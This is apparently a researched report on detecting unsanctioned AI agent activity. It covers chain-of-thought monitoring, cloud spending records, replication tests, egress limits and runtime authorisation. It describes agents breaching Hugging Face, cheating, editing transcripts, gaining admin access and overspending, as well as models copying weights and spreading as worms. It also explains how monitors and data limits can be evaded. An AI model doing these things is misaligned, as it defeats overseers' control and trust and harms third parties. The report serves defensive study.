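Correlating alerts from several detectors can reduce the false alarms that make rare events hard to detect. Suppose three detectors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless servers on a given day. If their errors are independent, all three will flag the same harmless server only about once in a million. In practice, the errors are rarely independent, because a routine software update might set off all three at once. A language model may be able to help by checking whether an update would explain the alerts.

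Hugging Face hasn't published the number of false alarms or missed attacks, so its account doesn't show how well the method works in general. Hugging Face also doesn't say exactly when the first alert came. The agents first obtained data from one of its servers early on July 11, and Hugging Face locked them out on July 13, so detection and response together took two to three days.

OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to detect the intrusion, but it had a harder problem. Nobody had permission to do what the agents were doing on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face only had to recognise an intrusion. OpenAI had asked the agents to do some hacking, so it had to work out which of their hacking went beyond that request.

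Hugging Face's lockout also came after the attack had peaked. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time early on July 12. They suspect an outside process ended those runs but don't know what it was.

Hugging Face also used language models in its investigation to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines.

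The analysis showed what the intruder had done but not who was responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know which model the agents were using. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it learned of OpenAI's involvement.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another model reads that reasoning and flags signs of misconduct. OpenAI already monitored its staff's coding agents this way, but its monitoring had not focused on research workloads. Its current system was not running on these tests.

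A monitor reading the agents' reasoning would have had plenty to flag. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others wrote openly about cheating, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Such reasoning shows what an agent is trying to do, so it could answer the question that the network scan left open.

Earlier research also supports the method. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI tested monitors in 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only its actions and answers. OpenAI described most leading models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so" and warned that the results might not carry over to real use.

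OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible and would not require especially early detection. The agents reached the internet just after midnight on July 8 and first extracted data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on July 11. The system could have sent the page as late as the early morning of July 10, more than two days after the agents got online, and still have given a full day's warning.

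The claim is still weaker evidence than a test on an incident the developers had not seen. OpenAI built the expanded system after studying this incident, and says that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour in past runs. Canale and Soulis's detector had the same problem on a smaller scale, because they corrected it using their own test results. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards and planned changes.

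OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised. Six hours after the first message on the main July board, 76 agents had posted there. Suppose 30,000 agents were running, and a monitor caught 90% of those 76 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It would have raised about 68 real alarms and 299 false ones, so fewer than one in five would have been real. By the time 1,200 agents had joined, the same monitor's precision would have been about 79%. The earlier a monitor has to give its warning, the lower its false-alarm rate needs to be. (Wijk and colleagues say only that there were tens of thousands of agents, so 30,000 is a guess, as are the error rates.)

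A page would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, staff knew about the message board and let the test run. The evidence that monitoring would have detected the activity is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would have prevented the breach.

Agents might also write less openly if they expected someone to read their reasoning. In this incident, many agents wanted to change the record of their actions because they expected the scorer to check it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents did not seem interested in changing the record of their reasoning. That was fortunate for the investigators, but people who design monitors can't count on agents leaving that record unaltered.

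### How far to trust the logs

Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of them. The alterations they found were small and obvious, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

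Ordinary gaps affected more transcripts than tampering did. Most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because sandboxes had restarted. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity.

Comparing two records in this way is a useful precaution for any deployer. An agent that alters its own transcript may still leave a message on a shared service, a connection in a network log or a charge on a bill. This works best if the agent can't change both records, but in this incident agents had gained administrator access to the service that held the messages. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to edit or delete messages but saw no attempt succeed.

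Another weakness is that the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to analyse the transcripts. They relied on these agents because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). They checked samples by hand and caught several errors, but they can't exclude the possibility that the model misled them. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

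### Changes to OpenAI's monitoring

OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, that it was expanding chain-of-thought monitoring. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the new system also includes classifiers that examine a model's internal activity at every token and flag worrying cases for further investigation. Unlike a monitor that only reads the reasoning, such a classifier doesn't depend entirely on what the model writes.

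The technical report that followed on August 26 sets a goal of monitoring every workload in which a model can use tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, the June 27 alert would probably have led to a pause, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on ending a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

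Other changes address signals that OpenAI missed or understood too late. It is extending its monitoring of identity requests and network activity across its research systems, and adding sensors to detect programs gaining extra privileges. A new escalation procedure will list unauthorised coordination between runs as a possible trigger and specify who can decide to stop the runs.

*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in late October. Classifiers of internal activity flag behaviour, a model reviews it, and an agent investigates it. A further automated investigation follows, and then a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has people try to defeat the system. The audits and attempts to defeat it are important because recorded incidents include only the ones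 somebody noticed.

The measures OpenAI published on November 18, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, rely less on staff to interpret alerts. OpenAI now trains its models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the 日本時事新聞 article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. The automatic stop would have addressed the failures of May and June more directly than the faster manual stop, because nobody gave an order to stop then.

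## An agent's $6,531 cloud bill and what spending records can show

In May 2026 an AI agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 with Amazon's cloud service in about a day while trying to scan DN42, a hobby network. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had also used other companies' computers, this agent rented its machines through its operator's account, so Amazon had a record of every one. But the operator learned of the cost only from a credit card charge.

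### What the agent rented

DN42 is a small imitation of the internet whose members connect their own machines to practise running networks. The main account of the episode, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), is by a DN42 member rather than the operator. It reproduces the message the agent posted on May 9 asking to join. The agent wrote that its user wanted an index of the network. The user had set a deadline of the following week, when the agent's Amazon Web Services (AWS) access key would expire.

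According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five machines, each with 48 virtual processors and a very fast connection, along with load balancers (which spread traffic across machines) and a service that runs code on demand. The agent's goal was to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case something failed. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole system. DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

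InfoQ doesn't report the cost of each item or the number of duplicates, so it's unclear whether the oversized machines or the duplication added more to the bill. Amazon later reduced the bill from $6,531 to $1,894. Only Amazon and the account holder could see the bill, so these figures presumably came from the operator, whose remarks appear in chat logs that Lan Tian collected.

It is also hard to say how much of this computing was unsanctioned. The operator had asked for the scan and given the agent full access to the AWS account. According to the chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed", which suggests the agent had gone beyond what the operator wanted. But the operator had set no spending limit, so there was nothing to compare the agent's choices with.

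The template was a file listing the resources Amazon should create, so a static check that read it beforehand could have flagged machines with 48 processors. The check would not have caught the duplication, because applying a template twice doesn't change the file. An agent with full access can also request machines directly, without a template.

Other agents besides the DN42 one have used more resources than anyone wanted. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents in a live laboratory environment and recorded uncontrolled resource consumption, among other problems.

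### Matching computing to approved work

Resource accounting starts with a note of what the deployer approved, in units the provider also records. For the DN42 scan, the note might have read "one small server for ten hours, costing no more than $5".

Next, the deployer needs to know which agent used which resources. InfoQ recommends a separate account for each agent's work, so that the deployer can see each agent's spending on a separate bill and restrict one agent without affecting the others. Separate credentials within a shared account can also show which agent made a request, but the agents may still share a bill and a spending limit.

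The deployer can then set a quota, which limits how much of a resource, such as processors, an account can use. The provider refuses any request above the quota, so the quota works even if the bill arrives weeks later. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, suggests blocking expensive types of machine in agents' accounts, because an agent that can start only small machines "caps its own damage". The deployer would also need to limit the number of machines, since hundreds of small ones can cost as much as a few large ones.

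Within those limits, the provider's activity log gives the earliest warning. AWS records a request to start a machine or call a model within minutes, according to InfoQ, but the cost can take a day to appear in billing data. An alert for any new machine with 48 processors could therefore have reached the DN42 operator while the bill was still small.

The last step is to compare the bill with the agent's log and the list of approved jobs. Suppose a deployer approved 10 hours of computing, the agent's log shows requests that account for 30 hours, and the provider bills for 34. The agent requested 20 hours that nobody approved. The other 4 billed hours are missing from the log, perhaps because the agent started a script that made its own requests or because someone else used the credential.

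The missing hours may also have a harmless explanation. AWS's *Understanding unexpected charges* warns that some of its services launch resources in other services, and that one of them automatically restarts anything a customer stops. A charge with no matching request is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that an agent did anything wrong.

### How late a budget alert arrives

A budget alert notifies the deployer when spending passes a chosen amount, but it depends on billing data that can arrive many hours after the spending. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs may pass the threshold before it sends an alert. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial*, cost data on its cloud typically takes 8 to 24 hours to arrive, and the system checks budgets against that data every 24 hours. If both steps take their full time, the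 alert comes two days late.

The DN42 bill shows how much such a delay can cost. Spread over 24 hours, $6,531.30 is about $272 an hour, so the agent would have reached a $50 limit in about 11 minutes. If an alert set at *L* dollars arrives *d* hours late, and the agent spends *r* dollars an hour, then

spending when the alert arrives = *L* + *rd*.

With *L* = 50 and *r* = 272, the delays in providers' documentation give these totals:

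| Control | Delay | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit that takes effect at once | None | $50 |
| Budget updated every hour | 1 hour | $322 |
| AWS budget, one gap between updates | 8–12 hours | About $2,200–$3,300 |
| Microsoft budget | 8–48 hours | About $2,200–$13,100 |

These figures assume a constant rate of spending. The agent kept duplicating its system, so it probably spent more slowly at first and faster later. In that case, it would have taken longer than 11 minutes to reach $50, and an early alert would have saved more than the table shows.

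Providers can shorten the delay. Huawei Cloud's *How Often Is a Budget Updated?* (2024) says that the company updates budgets and alerts hourly. The data company Snowflake offers hourly updates as an option, but its *Cost management — Updating budgets more frequently* (2025) notes that this option makes a budget more expensive to run.

Even an alert that arrives quickly doesn't stop the spending. Microsoft states that resources keep running after spending passes a budget threshold. AWS lets customers attach an action to a budget, such as a rule that blocks new resources, but the action depends on the same delayed data. Such a rule also wouldn't stop machines that were already running.

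### Hard spending limits

In 2026, Google introduced a hard limit that cuts off use when spending reaches a set amount. 武井, in *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, dates the public preview to July 27 and says Google's earlier budgets only sent notices. Customers could use those notices to trigger their own shut-off, but a reply in the forum thread *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis* quotes Google's warning that this didn't guarantee they would stay within budget.

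The new limit acts faster because it uses estimated costs instead of waiting for final figures, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. When the estimate reaches the limit, Google blocks new requests to the service for the rest of the month. It still completes requests already in progress, and the customer pays for any spending beyond the limit. Google says enforcement isn't instant and advises customers to set the limit slightly below the most they can afford.

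Google's limit would not have stopped an agent like the one at DN42, because it doesn't cover ordinary rented machines. It covers two services for calling models and two for running code on demand. A deployer would need a spending limit to control model calls and a quota to control machines.

The limit also lifts automatically at the start of each month. If an agent hits it on the 20th and nobody investigates, the agent can resume spending on the 1st. A customer who lifts the limit manually gets no further protection that month unless they raise the amount. A hard limit therefore contains the cost of unauthorised computing, but someone still has to find out what caused it.

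A faulty estimate could also cut off legitimate work. iTnews' *Shocked AWS customers receive astronomical bill estimates* reports that an update to Amazon's system for estimating bills went wrong. Customers could ignore the inflated estimates, but an automatic spending limit based on them might have shut down their services.

### A stolen model key at METR

Model calls can cost money even faster than rented machines. In March 2026, thieves stole an access key from METR, which evaluates AI models, and used it for three weeks. They used about $600,000 of credits, an average of roughly $1,190 an hour, which is more than four times the DN42 agent's rate. The thieves were people, not AI agents (METR, 2026), but an agent that took the key and made the same calls could have left much the same usage record.

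The key was on the personal server of a researcher who was running agents there through a web app. A flaw in the app had switched off its login. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR believes the thieves obtained no sensitive information.

METR gives three reasons why it missed such heavy use. Its evaluations normally make huge numbers of model calls, and staff were used to seeing error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users how many requests the model's developer had rejected for exceeding those limits. And the developer had given METR free credits for the calls, so there was no growing bill for anyone to notice.

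METR discovered the misuse when it recognised that the large increase in model use wasn't part of an evaluation. Staff then traced the calls to the researcher's server and replaced the stolen key. METR doesn't say what prompted it to compare the usage with its approved work, but a daily comparison could have exposed the theft much earlier.

The free credits show why deployers should count use as well as money. METR's bill was zero, as it was for the free workers in Zhu and Wang's example, but the number of calls and their list price were above zero. Google's spending limit, for example, ignores discounts and credits when it estimates costs, so free use would still count towards it.

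A spending limit on the key could have contained the theft even if no one had noticed it. At their average rate of spending, the thieves would have reached a $1,000 daily limit in about 50 minutes, and three weeks of use could not have exceeded about $21,000. METR says there was no way to set a spending limit on keys like this one at the time. It has since added spending alerts to keys where possible, begun monitoring for unusual use, and worked to remove alerts that were mostly noise.

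A similar theft from a three-person agency should have been much easier to detect. According to InfoQ, the agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Thieves took its access keys and spent $14,000 on model calls in one day, more than 900 times the usual monthly bill. Almost any spending threshold would have caught this, but InfoQ says the first sign was again the credit card charge. Amazon now offers a service, GuardDuty AI Protection, that monitors for people running up a customer's model bill, according to Last Week in AWS.

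### When nobody compares spending with the budget

Late spending data can't explain every missed overspend. *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job that used Anthropic's Claude, ran 860% over budget and failed. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the spending went unnoticed for nearly five months.

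An overrun of 860% implies a budget of about $190,000. If Amazon spent the money evenly over five months, it exceeded that budget after about 16 days, so a delay of a day or two in the billing data would have made little difference. Catching the overrun required comparing the job's cost with its budget, because the job was approved and would have passed a check against a list of approved jobs.

### Small or authorised-looking use

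Small amounts of unsanctioned computing can be hard to distinguish from normal variation in spending. Suppose a company's daily spending on model calls is normally distributed, with a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $100, and it sets an alert at $1,300. The alert would fire on about one ordinary day in 740. An agent that used an extra $50 a day without approval would cost the company $1,500 a month, but the alert would fire only about once in 160 days. Lowering the threshold to $1,100 would flag 31% of days with the extra use, but also 16% of ordinary days.

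Small, steady use is easier to detect in monthly totals, because random differences between days partly cancel out. If the days in this example are independent, a 30-day total has a standard deviation of about $550. An alert set two standard deviations above the average would fire in about 77% of months with the extra $1,500 of use and 2% of ordinary months. However, detection takes much longer. Monthly comparisons would also be less reliable in practice, because real spending tends to grow or shift as people start new projects.

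Providers can narrow the search for unapproved work by showing which service caused a cost increase. IT Brief UK describes a Google feature that checks for abnormal daily costs and identifies the three products most closely linked to each rise.

An agent can also misuse resources without exceeding its budget. Suppose a deployer allows $50 for a report, and the agent finishes it for $5 and spends another $40 on subagents for a different task. The $45 bill is below the limit, so no budget alert fires. A tighter budget would expose this more often, but it would also interrupt legitimate jobs that turned out harder than expected. To find the extra work, the deployer would have to look at what each subagent did.

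Spending records are harder to interpret when agents share an account. If ten agents use the same key and the bill rises by $500, the total doesn't show which agent was responsible, or whether one agent overspent by $700 while the others together spent $200 less than usual. The key stolen from METR belonged to an account for general use, so the thieves' calls were mixed with METR's own.

Finally, the bill may go to someone else. In the METR case, the theft showed up in METR's usage records because the thieves were using its account. If another company's agent had stolen the key, that company's model bill would not have included the stolen use, and might have fallen if the agent had stopped using its approved account.

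## Copies of a model: replication tests and limits on outgoing data

When an agent starts extra sessions of a hosted model, somebody is billed for them. If it instead copies the model to another machine, its deployer's bill may not change, because the copy runs without the original provider. But the agent has to transfer a very large file to that machine, and some AI companies now limit how much data can leave the systems that hold their models.

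### Two things called a copy

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and answers requests from customers. An agent that uses one can "copy itself" by opening a second session and passing on its instructions and notes. This transfers only text, and ten thousand tokens of notes take up about 40 kilobytes. The evidence is extra model requests, the provider's usage records and perhaps a new process on the machine that runs the scaffolding. The provider can end all these sessions by cutting off the account.

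Copying a model's weights to another machine creates a copy that the original provider can't switch off. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, 25 million times as much as those notes. The receiving machine needs enough storage for the file and, if the model is large, powerful GPUs. The evidence is therefore a huge transfer, a full disk, busy GPUs and a new program that answers model requests.

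Scanning the agent's code reveals little about either kind of copy, because the command to make one comes from the model's reply, not the agent's file. Scanning for the weights is more promising, since they are large files in a few common formats, but a company can search only its own machines.

### RepliBench

Most replication research has tested whether models can copy themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from 2025, divides the task into four abilities: obtaining the weights, installing a copy on new machines, obtaining money or compute, and keeping access to that compute while evading human control. It has 65 tasks in 20 families, all run in a sandbox with outside services simulated where possible.

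The institute tested seven models. The best was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9. Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and renting servers of a suitable size. None passed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching ID, and they struggled to set up lasting copies or get past the more realistic protections on model weights.

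Success at least once in ten attempts is a low bar. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will pass about half the time. A model that can do each part of a job may also fail at the whole job. If a job has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the model will complete it one time in sixteen. The AI Security Institute argued that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, but it didn't claim the reverse.

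### Complete copying in 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the whole process. They told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there, and counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Successful runs | Share, leaving out refusals | Share of all runs |
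|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The highest score is for an agent copying another model rather than itself. Agents running on Claude and GPT, which are hosted models, had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen, an open model. The Qwen agents did copy themselves. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

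The servers had none of the defences a real company would normally have, such as intrusion detection, and the agents knew which server to attack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

The worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) had to find its way around a whole network. It ran open models on the machines it took over, so no commercial provider could stop it by refusing requests or closing an account. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on an isolated network in fifteen week-long trials.

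Large GPUs may soon be unnecessary for self-replication. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined cheap household devices. The team found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. In October, Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

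A copy of a model running on TV boxes would be slow. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that a team linked 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a 26-billion-parameter model on them at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes. In a separate test, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated devices in four of five trials, but the team called this result an upper bound because the devices had an access port with no login. Saxton quotes the team as concluding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

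### Whether a defender would notice

No published replication test appears to have measured both a model's ability to replicate and whether defenders would detect it. RepliBench scored models on completed tasks. The worm's designers made no effort to hide it, and Palisade's servers had no monitoring. The success rates therefore don't show how many copies a network's defences would have caught, or how quickly.

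*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that a current large model's size would make its covert spread easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. Outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* agreed that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

Air and colleagues accept that a copy leaves evidence, including large transfers, unusual GPU use and new model servers, but they expect detection to be hard in practice. Their agents moved about 119 gigabytes for each copy of the larger Qwen model, using several methods and different settings each time, so one fixed signature would not have matched every run. Large transfers and new model servers are also routine at companies that work with AI.

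Both views could be right about different networks. A transfer of 119 gigabytes would stand out at a small accounting firm, but such a firm is unlikely to own the GPUs that the copy needs. The machines best able to run a large model tend to belong to organisations that move large models all the time. A cheap device such as a TV box regularly downloads gigabytes of video, and its owner probably doesn't monitor its traffic at all.

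A copy can also finish before anyone detects it. Each copy in Palisade's tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. That median covers intrusions in general, many of which presumably involve much less traffic than copying a model, so it may overstate the delay in detecting a copy. But even a daily review of traffic would be too late to stop the first copy.

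### Limits on outgoing data

A company that holds valuable model weights can limit the data leaving the systems that store them. This is a form of resource accounting that counts bytes instead of dollars and compares outgoing data with what normal work requires.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outgoing traffic. Model weights are large files, so stealing them over a slow connection takes a long time, and the unusual traffic gives security systems a chance to block the theft. Anthropic aimed to set the limits so low that even an attacker who had already broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It did not say it had achieved this, and it did not publish the limits.

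If the weights take up *S* bytes and the connection carries *B* bits a second, then

transfer time = 8*S* / *B*,

because a byte is eight bits. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 100 megabits a second it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The table compares it with the larger Qwen model and with a one-billion-parameter model that Saxton ran on a small home computer.

| Weights | At 1 megabit a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
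|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 93 days | 22 hours | 13 minutes |
| 119 gigabytes | 11 days | 2.6 hours | 95 seconds |
| 768 megabytes | 1.7 hours | 1 minute | Under 1 second |

Whether 22 hours is long enough depends on how fast the defenders respond. OpenAI began to stop its agents about five and a half hours after the alert of July 19. In that time, a connection at 100 megabits a second can carry about 250 gigabytes, which is a quarter of the one-terabyte model but more than twice the size of the 119-gigabyte one. These transfer times also assume that the thief copies the uncompressed file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that compression can make theft easier, so the actual times could be shorter.

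A hard cap on outgoing data, like a hard spending limit, protects better than an alert. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending models against the most capable attackers, would have hardware enforce the cap, so that it holds even if every detector fails. OpenAI's measures of November 2026 go further by giving its models no internet access during training.

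The cap can't be zero for a model that serves customers, because its replies have to leave the system. At a limit of about 3 megabits a second, stealing one terabyte would take 30 days. That limit would allow very roughly 100,000 tokens of plain text a second, though a popular service might need more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the replies, since text generally compresses better than weights do. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests removing the model's written reasoning before a reply leaves the protected area.

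*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a model server should match a request from outside, which would stop the server from starting a transfer by itself. A thief could still try to hide pieces of the weights in the replies to those requests. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tests a check on the replies themselves. The check can run after every reply while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, which is valuable when real thefts are so rare.

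The check missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token over 250 replies. At 0.03 bits per token, moving one terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, so leaks that slow pose little threat to a large model's weights, though they could still carry a small secret such as a password. This test comes closest to measuring detection in this area, but it covered a leak through replies, not an agent installing itself elsewhere.

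### Copies that the limits don't cover

Limits on outgoing data protect large, private weights. They protect small models much less, as the last row of the table shows. They don't stop a second session of a hosted model, because starting one moves no weights.

If a model's weights are openly published, an agent can replicate the model without sending the weights from its own machine. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent had the new machine download Qwen from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested this. A limit on the first machine's outgoing data would not have stopped that transfer. It would appear in the records of the receiving network and of Hugging Face, but it might look like an ordinary download of a popular model.

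Most deployers can't apply these limits to a hosted model, because its provider holds the weights. A deployer that runs an open model on its own machines can limit the data they send out, and this may also expose an agent sending out customer files. To detect a copy arriving, the deployer would have to monitor incoming downloads and look for unapproved model servers.

### Real cases

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly known case of an agent copying its own weights out of its developer's or deployer's systems without being told to. The published accounts of ROME and of the Hugging Face incident describe agents using machines without permission, but not copying their weights to those machines.

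Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. They also report that the UK institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

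The lack of known cases is more reassuring for large private models than for small open ones. A laboratory that limits outgoing data has a reasonable chance of noticing a terabyte leaving its network. If an agent installed a small open model on a neglected server, the owner might never find it, or might delete it without learning that an agent put it there.

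## Requiring permission before an acquired resource can be used

Limits on outgoing data can stop a copy even if nobody recognises it as one. Runtime authorisation extends this idea to anything an agent acquires. The agent can't use a new server, access key or subagent until a check permits it. Zhu and Wang designed such a check and tested it on a small scale. It could prevent much unauthorised computing, but only if agents can't get resources in ways that bypass it.

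### What a valid purchase leaves undecided

Zhu and Wang use an example to show that permission to buy a resource doesn't settle whether an agent may use what arrives. Suppose a task allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only machine. The agent orders it from an approved provider, pays $20 and gets a valid receipt, so every check on the purchase passes. But the machine comes with an administrator's credential and can reach outside networks.

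Refunds create a similar gap. If an agent returns an access key for a refund, its budget goes back up, but the key may still work. The agent could then buy another key with the same money and hold two where the deployer allowed one.

Two machines can have the same price, order and receipt but different powers. As with behavioural twins, a rule that checks only those records can't distinguish them, so inspecting the purchase more closely can't solve this problem.

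Cloud providers already handle one version of the problem. On AWS, permission to start a machine doesn't include permission to give it a particular role, which determines what the machine can do in the account. Google Cloud has a similar rule. A deployer could therefore prevent the $20 example on AWS by not letting the agent assign an administrator's role. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes such permission systems as the closest thing in use to a check on every call. However, these systems don't cover a free account that an agent opens with another company.

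### From order to activation

Zhu and Wang's design puts a broker, a piece of trusted software, between the agent and the provider. With the $20 machine, it would work like this:

1. **Hold.** The broker places the order and receives the machine, but keeps it switched off or unreachable. It also keeps the credential, so the agent has nothing it can use yet.
2. **Establish what it can do.** The broker queries the provider's records for the machine's actual permissions, network access and storage. A product description doesn't count as evidence. If the provider can't confirm a setting, the broker assumes the broadest power that the setting could give. If it can't put a limit on that power, the machine stays on hold.
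3. **Compare.** The broker adds the machine to everything the task's agents already hold and compares the total with the deployer's limits.
4. **Activate or refuse.** The administrator's credential goes beyond read-only access, so the broker refuses. If the machine had been read-only, the broker would have checked it once more for changes and then let the agent use it.

Even after activation, the agent gets only a reference to the machine, not the credential. It sends its requests through the broker, which issues a single-use permit for each protected action. If the deployer withdraws permission, the reference stops working.

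The broker compares totals because resources that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable together. A deployer might let an agent read confidential data or publish to the web, but not both. Limits can also fail when several agents share a job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two others with the same permission. Both stay within their limits, but the deployer ends up with two items. Sahoo and Shenk (*Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, 2026) analysed a five-agent model by hand and found that 10 of the 31 possible groups could restart a workload after an order to stop it, though no agent could do so alone.

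The same steps apply to other resources, but the broker has to withhold different things:

| Resource | What the broker withholds | Evidence of what it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | The key itself | The issuer's record of its permissions |
| Rented machine | Power, network access or a way to log in | The provider's record of its settings and role |
| Subagent | Its address and credentials, so nobody can give it work | Records of its identity and the powers passed to it |

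A subagent's description of itself isn't enough to decide whether to permit its use, because it may leave out some of the subagent's powers. The design doesn't apply if a provider can only send a key straight to the agent, because the broker then can't withhold the key.

### Eighteen staged cases

Zhu and Wang tested the sequence on one computer using containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. They used the components that send requests to tools in two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. For each agent, they staged one legitimate case and eight cases with a fault that the broker should catch.

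| Fault | Cases | Containers created | Containers started |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unregistered tool, missing context or altered request | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing permit, or a change after approval | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Second use of a single-use approval | 2 | 2 | 2, on the permitted first use only |

Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised start. The eight cases with a missing permit or a late change are the most informative, because the container already existed by then and the broker kept it from starting.

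In a separate test that used no real resources, the design accepted all 20 legitimate sequences and refused all 40 unsafe ones. The sequences covered paid services, usage quotas, computing, credentials and subagents.

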